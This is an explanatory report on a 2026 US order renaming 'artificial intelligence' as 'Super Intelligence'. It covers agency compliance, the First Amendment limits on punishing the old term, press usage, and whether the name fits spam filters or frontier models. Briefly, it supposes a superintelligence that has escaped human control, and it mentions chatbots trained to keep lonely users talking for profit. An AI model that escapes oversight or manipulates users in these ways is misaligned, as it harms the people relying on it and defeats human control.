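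Scribner made the first check on 8 October, a few hours after the post, by looking at government websites. AI.gov and the page of the White House's science office both still used the old vocabulary. Kratsios, the official responsible for defining the new term, runs that office. An Axios reporter also put a question about AI to the chatbot on another government site, America.gov. The chatbot replied that the executive branch calls the subject Super Intelligence, "not the older term you used". Somebody had evidently set it up to reply this way within nine days of the order.

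The White House's fact sheet on the renaming has the same problem. The site menu above the text includes "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov". The old name is still there because nobody has edited the menu, which appears across the site. Changing the AI.Gov address would be harder, because the government would have to move that whole site to a new address and redirect the links.

The new term has been easier to apply to new initiatives than to existing ones. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, reported on 6 November that the Justice Department had set up a unit to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI", and promised to prosecute "SI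 misconduct". Giella attributes this guidance to the task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In its announcement, the department refers to the task force as its own, so she seems to have confused two groups with nearly the same name.

The guidance is also the clearest case so far in which the new name could cause a practical problem. If the department is using the order's definition, a firm with an ordinary customer-service chatbot uses SI, and prosecutors may examine how it manages the risks. A compliance officer who thinks "superintelligence" means only a hypothetical machine could read the headline and conclude that the guidance doesn't apply to the firm.

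The Pentagon's compliance is harder to judge. Its known lapses, over Project Meridian and in Hegseth's interview, date from the first week after the order. By 18 November, Terrill (2026) had reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had adopted the new term, even though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. Army Times, which published the article, still indexed it under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but the Pentagon may or may not have renamed the office by then. Office names tend to change slowly anyway because they appear in budgets, contracts and organisation charts.

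In the most recent account, an article of 6 December, Giella concludes that officials "have been mostly compliant", although some of the largest agencies use both names in memos and on their websites. Her examples come from individual pages she read, and she describes two of them in enough detail to assess.

One is the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the supply chain for the technology. It introduces the programme as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down. This looks like a real lapse, because the department had told its staff to change its websites at least six weeks earlier, and somebody had plainly applied the new name to the opening description. Whoever did so most likely stopped there, though the department may instead have copied the lower part from an older text.

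The other is an Energy Department announcement of awards under the Genesis Mission, its programme for using the technology in science. The department wrote that the awards would "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", as the order requires. It listed 12 projects from its Office of Science, and half have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations and Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization. This is weak evidence of disobedience, because these are the titles of particular research projects and the scientists may have chosen them before the order existed, though the department could have insisted on new ones.

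## Could the government punish someone for saying "artificial intelligence"?

In most cases, it could not do so lawfully. The government can discipline its employees for using "artificial intelligence" in official documents, and it can set the wording of some of the work it pays for. For now, it can probably also keep a reporter out of the Oval Office for using the term. It cannot fine, prosecute or blacklist people for using it in their own speech. The post imposed nothing on anyone, so nobody had grounds to sue over it.

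### Federal employees at work

Under the government-speech doctrine, the First Amendment limits what the government can do about other people's speech but not what it says in its own name. According to the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary that Silverman quotes, a government speaking for itself is generally "entitled to say what it wishes". Without some such rule, a health department that urged people to stop smoking would also have to publish the case for cigarettes. Trump could therefore choose the Energy Department's vocabulary, as long as he did not contradict a statute.

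Employees who write for a department are speaking for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor claimed that his superiors had punished him for a memo criticising the basis for a search warrant. The Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, because he had written the memo as part of his job. A Justice Department press officer who challenged a penalty for continuing to write "AI" after the October memo would probably lose for the same reason, though civil-service law would entitle many employees to notice and a chance to reply before a serious penalty.

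Away from work, employees have more protection. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Court sided with an Illinois teacher whom the school board had fired for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. Courts now weigh an employee's interest in speaking about public matters against any disruption to the employer's work. An Energy Department chemist who wrote "artificial intelligence" in a letter to a newspaper probably wouldn't disrupt the department's work. A talk at a scientific conference is a harder case, because she might be speaking for the department or for herself.

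The government-speech doctrine does not let officials claim private speech as their own. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court refused to treat trademarks as government speech merely because a federal office registers them, and warned that the doctrine could be dangerously misused.

### Contractors and grant recipients

The rule against compelled speech, which one of Trump's followers raised in reply to the post, protects people outside the government. The Supreme Court applied it to schoolchildren who refused to salute the flag in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), and to a New Hampshire driver who covered the state motto on his license plate in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977).

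The First Amendment also forbids officials from retaliating against people for their speech. Someone who sues for retaliation generally has to show that the speech was protected, that an official did something harmful enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the official would not have done it if not for the speech. A computer scientist who says "artificial intelligence" out of habit has as much right to the phrase as someone who says it in protest.

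Contractors can agree to give up some choice of words. If a department pays a firm to write the department's web pages, those pages are government speech and the contract can require "SI". That rule doesn't cover the firm's own website. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), county commissioners in Kansas had ended a rubbish haulier's contract after he criticised them. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing existing work in retaliation for speech, subject to the kind of balancing it uses for government employees. It did not decide whether bidders for new work have the same protection, and refusing to hire a firm would be the easiest way to punish it for its vocabulary.

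The leading case on grants is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received federal money for fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court accepted that Congress can decide what a programme pays for, but struck down the condition because it also controlled what the groups said outside the programme. By that reasoning, an agency could ask a university to write "Super Intelligence" in its progress reports, but could not make the university rename an artificial intelligence laboratory funded by private donations.

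A grant recipient can also win in court and still not get the money. On 31 March 2026 Judge Randolph Moss ruled that Trump's order to end federal funding for the broadcasters NPR and PBS was unconstitutional. PBS called the order "textbook unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination and retaliation", according to CNN's *Trump’s Move to End Federal Funding for NPR and PBS Was Unconstitutional* (2026). But much of the money had passed through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, as Moss explained in *NPR v. Trump* (2026), and in July 2025 Congress had cancelled that corporation's funding for the next two years at Trump's request.

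### Companies that need licences or approvals

An official who cannot ban a phrase may still suppress it by pressuring someone who could lose a licence. The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. It could not ban books, but it sent distributors and the police lists of titles it found objectionable. Its notices to distributors thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Max Silverstein, a wholesaler, received at least 35 notices, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what he had done about them. He withdrew the books, and four publishers sued.

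The Court ruled eight to one for the publishers. The notices were phrased as advice, but Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not "lightly disregard" officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The commission had in effect suppressed books without having to prove in court that any of them was obscene. The Court still allowed officials to consult distributors privately if the aim was genuinely to help them comply with the law.

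*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more direct power, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also wrote to banks and insurers, urging them to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views they dislike. The Court distinguished coercion from persuasion by considering the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took the message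 as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

The ruling still allowed officials such as Vullo to criticise the NRA as harshly as they liked and to enforce insurance law against real violations. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court turned away people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their social media posts. They had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible.

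Suppose the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves transfers of broadcast licences, told a television company that its merger would go more smoothly if its presenters said "SI". That would look a lot like *Vullo*. He would be within his rights if he only called the presenters old-fashioned.

A formal rule for listed companies, such as the SEC mandate that Trump promised in November, would raise a compelled speech question instead. The government can require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts. But in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of an SEC rule that made some companies report that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free", a phrase about minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Two of the three judges did not accept that this was a neutral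 statement of fact. A rule requiring the term "Super Intelligence" seems at least as vulnerable, since companies would have to apply it to products such as spam filters, while their own engineers reserve it for far more capable systems.

### Journalists who want access

The closest precedent for a dispute over the new name is the exclusion of the Associated Press (AP) in 2025. Three days after Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico, the agency said it would keep using the old name while acknowledging the new one. Axios' *Appeals court allows White House AP ban to continue* (2025) reports that the AP wanted to avoid confusing readers around the world. On 11 February White House officials told the AP that its reporters could not enter the Oval Office, Air Force One and other limited spaces until it wrote "Gulf of America". The officials thus stated their motive, which people who allege retaliation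 usually have to infer.

Only a small group of reporters, the press pool, gets into those spaces. The AP had held two permanent places in it for over a century, according to the district court's opinion in *Associated Press v. Budowich*. The rest of the White House press corps, well over 1,000 people, can hold "hard passes", which give them access to the ordinary press facilities.

The AP sued three White House officials on 21 February. Three days later Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, refused to restore its access immediately but said the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). On 8 April he granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while a case continues. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Associated Press v. Budowich*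 (2025), attributes the loss of access to the AP's "editorial choice" and concludes that once the government admits some journalists to a room, it cannot exclude others because of their viewpoints. A week later the White House abolished the pool place reserved for wire services, which also affected Reuters and Bloomberg.

On 6 June a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended most of the injunction by two votes to one. Judge Neomi Rao, joined by Judge Gregory Katsas, reasoned that the president had not opened the Oval Office and similar spaces to private speech, so he could consider journalists' viewpoints when choosing whom to admit. The panel left the injunction in force for the much larger East Room. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented. Trump called the ruling a "Big WIN over AP" (The Hill, *Trump hails court ruling allowing White House to restrict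 AP access*).

On 22 July, the full court refused to reconsider the suspension. Judge Justin Walker stressed that it set no precedent and did not settle the merits, which makes it weaker authority for a similar ban over "artificial intelligence". In a 2025 statement, a D.C. Circuit judge also described accepting a new name as "at least in part a political choice". By that reasoning, refusing to use "Super Intelligence" would be political speech too.

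Lawyers for both sides argued the full appeal on 24 November 2025 (Bauder, 2025, *AP, Trump administration argue press-access case before federal appeals court*). Two of the judges suggested that the president has some room to discriminate by viewpoint at certain events (Foretek, 2025, *DC Circ. Panel Likely To Keep AP Out Of Press Pool*). As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled, and the White House can still exclude the AP from the smaller spaces.

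Reporters have had more success in court when the White House took away their passes. On 18 September 2026, three weeks before the post, Trump announced on Truth Social that he was barring CNN, MS NOW and Politico over coverage he called false and negative. Gavel Grab's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico Reporters* (2026) reports that Judge Timothy Kelly restored their access on 24 September and granted a preliminary injunction on 13 October. Under *Sherrill v. Knight*, a 1977 decision of the same appeals court, the White House must tell a journalist why it is refusing a pass and allow a reply, and it had done neither before revoking these passes. Kelly also found that the outlets would probably win their claims of retaliation and viewpoint discrimination.

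His order does not require the White House to admit anyone to the Oval Office or Air Force One. The administration appealed the next day (Katz, 2026, *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House*), and no decision appears to have followed.

Court rulings on the Pentagon's press restrictions have also been mixed. A district judge found in March 2026 that its press credential policy violated the First and Fifth Amendments, as he recalled in *NYT v DoD* (2026). But in July, the appeals court sided with the department on its requirement that reporters have escorts, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026).

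A newspaper that keeps writing "artificial intelligence" could therefore probably lose a seat on Air Force One, at least while the AP ruling stands, but it should be able to keep its hard passes. Officials can also refuse its reporters interviews. Gavel Grab notes that in *Baltimore Sun v. Ehrlich* (2006), another appeals court rejected a retaliation claim against a governor who had told his staff not to talk to two journalists.

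### Private citizens

People who want nothing from the government are the safest from punishment. No statute forbids the term "artificial intelligence," and a president cannot create a crime by posting on social media. The Constitution uses the word "enemies" in its definition of treason, but courts have taken it to mean hostile foreign powers, and the crime requires giving them aid and comfort.

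Foreigners in the United States have more to lose, because the government controls their visas. In 2025 the State Department announced a visa policy against foreign nationals it considered complicit in censoring Americans. It later used the policy to bar or try to remove people, including leaders of groups that study technology companies, according to *CITR v Rubio* (2026), a district court opinion of 14 July. Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the policy, as Internet Cases' *Anti-Trump judge blocks visa policy designed to protect Americans from foreign censorship* reports. The case is about work on content moderation, not the name of AI. Still, a foreign AI researcher could reasonably worry more than a citizen about being called "the enemy".

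### What the post would need before someone could sue

Trump called people an unpleasant name in the post, and officials may generally do that. In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a college board's formal censure of an elected member was not retaliation. The ruling suggests that harsh official words are a weak basis for a lawsuit when no penalty is attached, but the Court limited it to elected bodies disciplining their members, so it doesn't prove that a president may denounce anyone he likes.

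Fear of what the government might do next is not enough to sue either. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people who objected to the Army's surveillance of civilians said it discouraged them from speaking. The Court dismissed their case, five to four, because they showed no specific harm or threat of specific harm.

A lawsuit would therefore need an identifiable target, a sanction that an official had imposed or credibly threatened, and evidence that the old term was the reason. For example, if an agency canceled a small firm's contract to maintain a database in January 2027, and an official wrote in an email that the firm "still says AI" on its website, the firm would have a serious claim. Trump's post would be useful evidence because it would help explain why the official cared about the word. Kelly used Trump's announcement in a similar way in September. When the government argued that the three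 outlets endangered national security, he pointed out that Trump had complained only about their coverage.

The firm would sue the agency or the official rather than the president, because a president is immune from damages for official acts and courts are very reluctant to issue orders against him. Kelly's injunction binds the defendants "except for President Trump".

Trump's later attacks on the Wall Street Journal and Shannon Bream come a little closer, because he named his targets. The SEC also regulates Fox's publicly traded parent company, so he had slightly more power to back up his talk of a mandate than it seemed. But he did not say that Fox would suffer if Bream kept saying "AI".

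### Caution without a sanction

The drawback of requiring a concrete threat, as the courts do, is that a vague warning can inhibit people more than a precise one, because they can't tell how to avoid it. People who give in early also never suffer the injury that would let them sue. Silverstein withdrew his books although nobody had prosecuted him. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said of remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show that day, after a large owner of local stations had said it would drop the programme, and brought it back six days later. But Carr had a named target and power over broadcasters' licences, so the episode is only weak evidence about the effect of a post that named no target and involved no such power.

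To show that the post had a similar effect, someone would have to find people who stopped using the old term because of it. A general rise in the use of "SI" would not show this, because the order or a wish to please a customer could also explain it. A better test would compare organisations that depend on federal money or approvals with similar ones that don't, using texts not written for the government, such as product pages and university news releases. If the dependent organisations dropped "artificial intelligence" faster, and the gap opened after 8 October rather than after 29 September, fear of the president would be a plausible explanation.

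Internal emails would be stronger evidence, for example a lawyer's advice to change a brochure just in case. Anonymous surveys could reach people who would never complain in public. Nobody appears to have published a study using either. The continued use of "AI" on earnings calls is evidence against a large effect on the biggest companies, but it is weak evidence about a small laboratory that depends on one federal grant.

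## Is "super intelligence" a more accurate name?

"Super intelligence" is not a more accurate name for most of what it covers. Trump's complaint about the old name has some merit, because "artificial" can make the technology sound fake. The best systems also now beat every human at some difficult tasks, but the order applies the new name to everything that meets the statutory definition, including spam filters. Researchers and lawmakers already use nearly the same word for a machine that, as far as anyone knows, does not exist yet.

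### The administration's case

The White House's main argument is that the technology now does more than its name suggests. In a passage that Giella quotes, it wrote that American systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. It said the most capable ones "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", because they amplify human ingenuity and let people do things in science and medicine that were impossible before. If "artificial intelligence" means a copy of human thinking, the name understates the abilities of a machine that gets further than any human has.

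This argument has become stronger since Trump signed the order. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn round, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. No human proof of the local smoothing conjecture existed, so the models cannot have been imitating one.

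On the day of the signing, Trump said, "It's not artificial. We all agree on that," according to Mills (2026), in *Trump Calls "Artificial Intelligence" Users Enemies*. On 4 December, Giella reports, he called the technology "indeed super" and the new name "a much more accurate term". He also said, "Sometimes it might be too super," and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". This is the closest he has come to the older meaning of "super intelligence", though he may not have had in mind the people who use it that way, who mostly worry about machines too capable to control.

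White House spokesperson Liz Huston gave a different kind of reason on 27 October, telling Silverman that the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities" and that it reinforces the administration's focus on innovation and economic growth. In the Truth Social post that prompted the question, Trump had justified a ban on the old term by "its inaccuracy". The two reasons can conflict, because a name that reflects what a technology may become can misdescribe what it is now. The White House passage has the same difficulty, because it describes a trend in which the systems "increasingly represent" a new era as they improve.

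Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, defended the name on this ground. He told Giella that superintelligence is the next stage of the technology and that adopting the term "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. This is probably the most defensible argument for the name, but it justifies the name as a forecast, whereas Trump says the name is accurate today.

Some observers doubt that the name was chosen for its accuracy. On 1 October, Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, attributed the renaming to a White House fear that a backlash against AI and data centres could stifle economic growth and "cede technological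 dominance to China". Even if both are right about the motive, a name chosen for its effect on the public can still be accurate.

### Does "artificial" mislead?

"Artificial" can mean made by people, as in an artificial lake, or imitation, as in artificial flowers. Trump was objecting to the second meaning when he made the remark, reported by The New World, that "artificial" is "a fake word". Jeff Bezos had the same meaning in mind on 7 October when, as Mills reports, he told Fox News that "nobody wants an artificial sweetener or artificial flavoring".

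In the first meaning, "It's not artificial" is false, since people design, build and train these systems. In the second, it is reasonable to say of a machine that proves new theorems, although philosophers still disagree about whether such a machine understands anything. The philosopher John Haugeland made the same complaint in the 1980s and suggested "synthetic intelligence" as a better name, by analogy with synthetic diamonds, which are real diamonds made in a factory.

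The White House's claim that today's systems far exceed what the founders of the field envisioned is weaker. In their 1955 proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to make machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves", which describes the best systems of 2026 rather well. The founders expected more than mimicry, though they badly underestimated how long it would take to achieve.

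On 2 December, Ambuj Tewari, a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of Michigan, responded to the order with a history of the name, *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* (Tewari, 2026). He writes that McCarthy wanted a name that would separate his work on reasoning and logical deduction from cybernetics. McCarthy did not choose "artificial" to suggest a fake. Other names were available, and researchers used some of them. Tewari argues that this history helps explain why the name has endured and why the new one is a poor replacement. "Artificial intelligence" is now the name of a large scientific field with its own societies, journals and conferences. After seventy years, most people probably hear the phrase as a label and give little thought to the adjective, as with "artificial satellite".

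David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Barack Obama, makes the opposite complaint to Trump's in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, an essay published in Time on 23 October (Litt, 2026). He argues that the language people share about the technology already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and "far too little on artifice". By that standard the new name is worse on both counts, because it drops "artificial" and adds "super".

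The word "artificial" is a small reminder that somebody made the technology and had reasons for making it that way. This might matter when a chatbot tells a lonely user it is glad to hear from them. It writes this because of how a company trained it, and the company may profit if the user keeps talking. Someone who wants to promote the technology will see the reminder as a drawback, while someone who thinks people trust chatbots too readily will want to keep it.

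Even if "artificial" is misleading, "super" isn't necessarily a better word. "Super intelligence" doesn't indicate that the intelligence belongs to a machine, and could equally describe a brilliant child. The long-established term "machine intelligence" would have met Trump's complaint without implying anything about how capable the machine is.

### What "superintelligence" already meant

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the term widely known, described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

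Both versions require the intellect to be much better than people at nearly everything. The 1998 version also compares it with the best human in each field. A machine that plays chess better than the world champion but negotiates worse than an average diplomat would not qualify.

In 1998, Bostrom used the breadth requirement to argue that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they do things that no individual could. He wrote that they are not intellects and are much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

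People in the industry still use the word in this sense, which doesn't cover ordinary AI such as spam filters. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Giella.

The main expert objection to the renaming is that "superintelligence" already has a distinct and widely accepted meaning. Baobao Zhang, who studies the politics of AI at Syracuse University, makes this objection and points out that no current system has reached the level the word describes. She also warns that using it for existing systems would complicate discussions of safety and regulation. Mills reported her argument on 9 October. Dubé also raised the older meaning in a Newsweek interview, which Stanciuc cites in her article of 9 October. His objection is notable because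 he specializes in marketing, and the new name is meant at least partly to market the technology.

The government is free to use a word in its own way, but Trump also said that "super intelligence" was a more accurate name. Readers can test that claim by comparing the name with particular systems.

### A spam filter

An email filter learns to recognise spam by counting how often words appear in spam and in other mail. Suppose half of all incoming messages are spam, and the word "lottery" appears in 2% of spam and 0.01% of other mail. A message containing "lottery" is then 200 times as likely to be spam as not, a probability of about 99.5%. A simple filter combines the odds for many words and moves the message to the junk folder if the result passes a threshold.

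A spam filter meets the statutory definition because people set its objective, it makes a prediction about each message, and the prediction changes a virtual environment, the inbox. Under the order, a federal agency that describes its spam filter should therefore call it Super Intelligence.

The filter does surpass people at its one task. A large email provider's filter sorts more messages in a day than a person could read in a lifetime, but it can't summarise a message, answer it or notice that the sender sounds upset. In his 2014 book, Bostrom did not count even the chess engine Deep Fritz, a much more impressive program, as superintelligent, because it was smart only about chess.

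None of the White House's reasons for the name applies to the filter either. They concern "today's frontier systems", which can unlock new forms of creativity. The filter is based on eighteenth-century probability theory, and engineers have used filters like it for decades. The most serious weakness in the administration's case is that its reasons cover only a few exceptional systems, while the order applies the name to every system. If the order had covered only frontier systems, the claim of accuracy would be much easier to defend.

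"Artificial intelligence" covers the same enormous range, but it doesn't have this problem, because it makes no claim about how intelligent anything is.

### A leading model of late 2026

The most capable models come much closer to qualifying as "super intelligence". No public test compares any one of them with the best humans in every field, so the evidence has to come from several systems, and it varies widely by subject.

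These models are already well ahead of people in parts of mathematics, as the local smoothing proof shows, and at least competitive with skilled professionals in software. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, times skilled humans on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and that they usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation.

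By the same measure, a model fails about half of the 27-hour tasks. This failure rate alone does not put it below human level, because skilled people also fail at long, difficult tasks. But matching or beating skilled people is a lower standard than greatly exceeding the best of them.

AI systems do less well on other tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's changes. This was the best score in Anthropic's comparison, but about half of the work was not good enough to use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that in an October test of seven chatbots, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. A competent election clerk would do better, though the chatbots' errors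 may have come from poor information rather than poor reasoning.

Bostrom's definition also includes social skills and general wisdom. It is hard to compare a model with the wisest people alive, and a theorem doesn't help with that comparison. The burden of proof is on anyone who says the models greatly exceed those people, and nobody has produced evidence that they do.

On current evidence, a leading model of late 2026 is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It is superhuman in some fields, roughly expert in others and unreliable at some fairly ordinary work. Mills notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls this unevenness "jagged". "Super" accurately describes some of what the model does but overstates its ability as a whole.

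Mills supports Zhang's point against the name with a 2023 Google DeepMind ranking that put ChatGPT at Level 1, "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". That ranking is weak evidence about systems that now prove theorems no human could. Zhang's conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin than the ranking suggests.

The margin may also shrink quickly. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the length would grow tenfold, and public models would complete half of all tasks that take a professional nearly seven working weeks. METR mostly tests software tasks, so even this would not show that the models outperform people in practically every field. But "super intelligence" could become accurate for the best systems while Trump is still in office, though not for simpler AI such as spam filters.

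| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order? | A superintelligence by Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns | Yes | No |
| A leading AI model of late 2026 | Yes | No, on current evidence |
| A future machine far better than the best people in nearly every field | Yes, if it pursues human-defined objectives | Yes |
| A biologically enhanced brain with the same abilities | No | Yes |

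The last two rows show that although the order applies the older word to more machines, it also excludes some things that word covers. Bostrom's definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of, while the statute covers only machine-based systems. The statute also refers to "human-defined objectives", so a lawyer could argue that a machine that had escaped human control and was pursuing its own aims, the kind of superintelligence people fear most, did not count as Super Intelligence. A court might well reject that argument because people set the objectives the machine was originally trained on.

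### Can one name serve both uses?

The two meanings of "super intelligence" are easy to confuse because the same officials, companies and senators constantly discuss both existing systems and the far more capable ones that might follow. Many other words have two meanings without causing much confusion. Hardly anyone confuses a "bug" in a program with an insect, for example, because the two seldom come up in the same conversation.

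Writing "super intelligence" as two words helps a little to distinguish it from "superintelligence" in print, but the two sound the same in speech, and writers are already confusing them. Giella explains the two spellings in her article but also writes that the order told agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", in one word. The introduction to the lawyer Jennifer Dickey's analysis in *AI by any other name?* also uses one word, although Dickey uses two in the analysis itself. If careful writers on the subject mix up the spellings, casual readers will too.

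In a 30 September response to the order, Dickey, like the law firm Wiley, focuses on companies that have to reconcile the new federal vocabulary with rules and contracts that still say "AI". She thinks their harder task is keeping track of two sets of terms that don't always cover the same technology, and she advises them against asking whether to change every reference. A company can handle the overlap by defining the terms in its documents, but this is harder to do in a conversation or a headline.

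Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to keep the distinction. On 1 December he wrote on X that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI" unless it was referring to a frontier language model "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". His usage is looser than Bostrom's, since a model that is only close would qualify. But it would still give lawmakers separate terms for the whole technology and its most powerful form, which they need if they want to treat the two differently.

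### Reading a ban on superintelligence

The need for the distinction is clearest in proposals to ban superintelligence. In the first week of December, Giella reports, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He would temporarily stop work on today's most powerful systems and prohibit something far beyond them.

If "superintelligence" means what the order means by "Super Intelligence", the proposal stops making sense. Its ban would cover every system under the statutory definition, including spam filters, credit card fraud checks and hurricane forecasting models. Its pause would be pointless, because the ban would already outlaw everything the pause covers.

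In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. If the federal term "Super Intelligence" replaced both "AI" and "superintelligence", the statement would praise Super Intelligence and then call for a ban on it.

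The legal risk is small because a bill in Congress would normally contain its own definition, which a court would apply. The risk to public debate is larger. An opponent could tell voters that a senator wants to ban "Super Intelligence", which the government says includes the software that protects their bank accounts. Polls about a ban in 2025 and 2027 might get different answers only because people's understanding of the term had changed. There seems to be no documented case of either so far.

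The confusion can also hurt the administration. Someone who knows only the technical meaning of the term could read the Energy Department's announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" and think the department is funding the machine that Sanders wants to ban.

Researchers have a more explicit term for that machine, "artificial superintelligence", but it contains the word Trump is trying to get rid of. A federal official who needs to discuss a ban would do better to describe the machine, for instance as one that far outperforms the best experts in nearly every field, and to say that the government's term "Super Intelligence" covers much more.

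## How did the press respond?

Most news organisations kept using "artificial intelligence" and "AI". They generally used "super intelligence" only when quoting officials, naming a government body or reporting on the renaming. Trump complained about The Wall Street Journal in October and a Fox News presenter in November, but neither is known to have switched terms.

### What newsrooms printed

Published stories are the best guide to a newsroom's choice of words, but they can't show whether an editor set a rule or reporters are writing as they always have.

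The Associated Press (AP) matters more than most outlets because others reprint its stories and many follow its stylebook. On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech and six days before the order, it reported the State Department's email to diplomats in a story carried by Canada's Winnipeg Free Press. The AP put both terms in quotation marks, wrote the new one in lower case, and described the speech as an "attempt to rebrand the technology".

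The fact-checking site PolitiFact responded to the order on 7 October, the day before the post. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump renamed AI to 'super intelligence.' What is it?*, used "AI" for the technology and pointed out that the industry already applied Trump's label to something nobody had developed yet. Scribner similarly wrote in Axios's story on the post that the new name "clashes with established terminology in the technology industry".

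Newsweek ended Silverman's 27 October article about Trump's promise to ban "AI" with a disclosure that its staff had produced the story with the help of "Martyn, our AI assistant".

Conservative outlets made much the same choice. MIT Technology Review found that Newsmax had not adopted the new name by early November. Townhall, a conservative news and opinion site, covered the promised ban on 28 October in Charles (2026), *Donald Trump Just Declared War on This Term*. The page's menu listed a feature called "Patriot AI", though that is a product name, which a company has reasons to keep whatever its editors think of Trump's argument.

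The new term has entered news copy most easily as part of official names, since reporters can hardly cover a government body without naming it. On 4 October the Washington Examiner published Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, but still indexed the article under "artificial intelligence". The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026).

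Journalists writing in other languages also have to translate the new term. On 28 October the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a report by 张, *特朗普要求政府文件弃用“AI”、改称“SI”，《华尔街日报》被点名批评*, which translates "Super Intelligence" as 超级智能, the word Chinese writers already use for superintelligence in the older sense. In English the spelling distinguishes the two meanings, but Chinese readers have to work out from context which one the writer means.

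### Officials who corrected journalists

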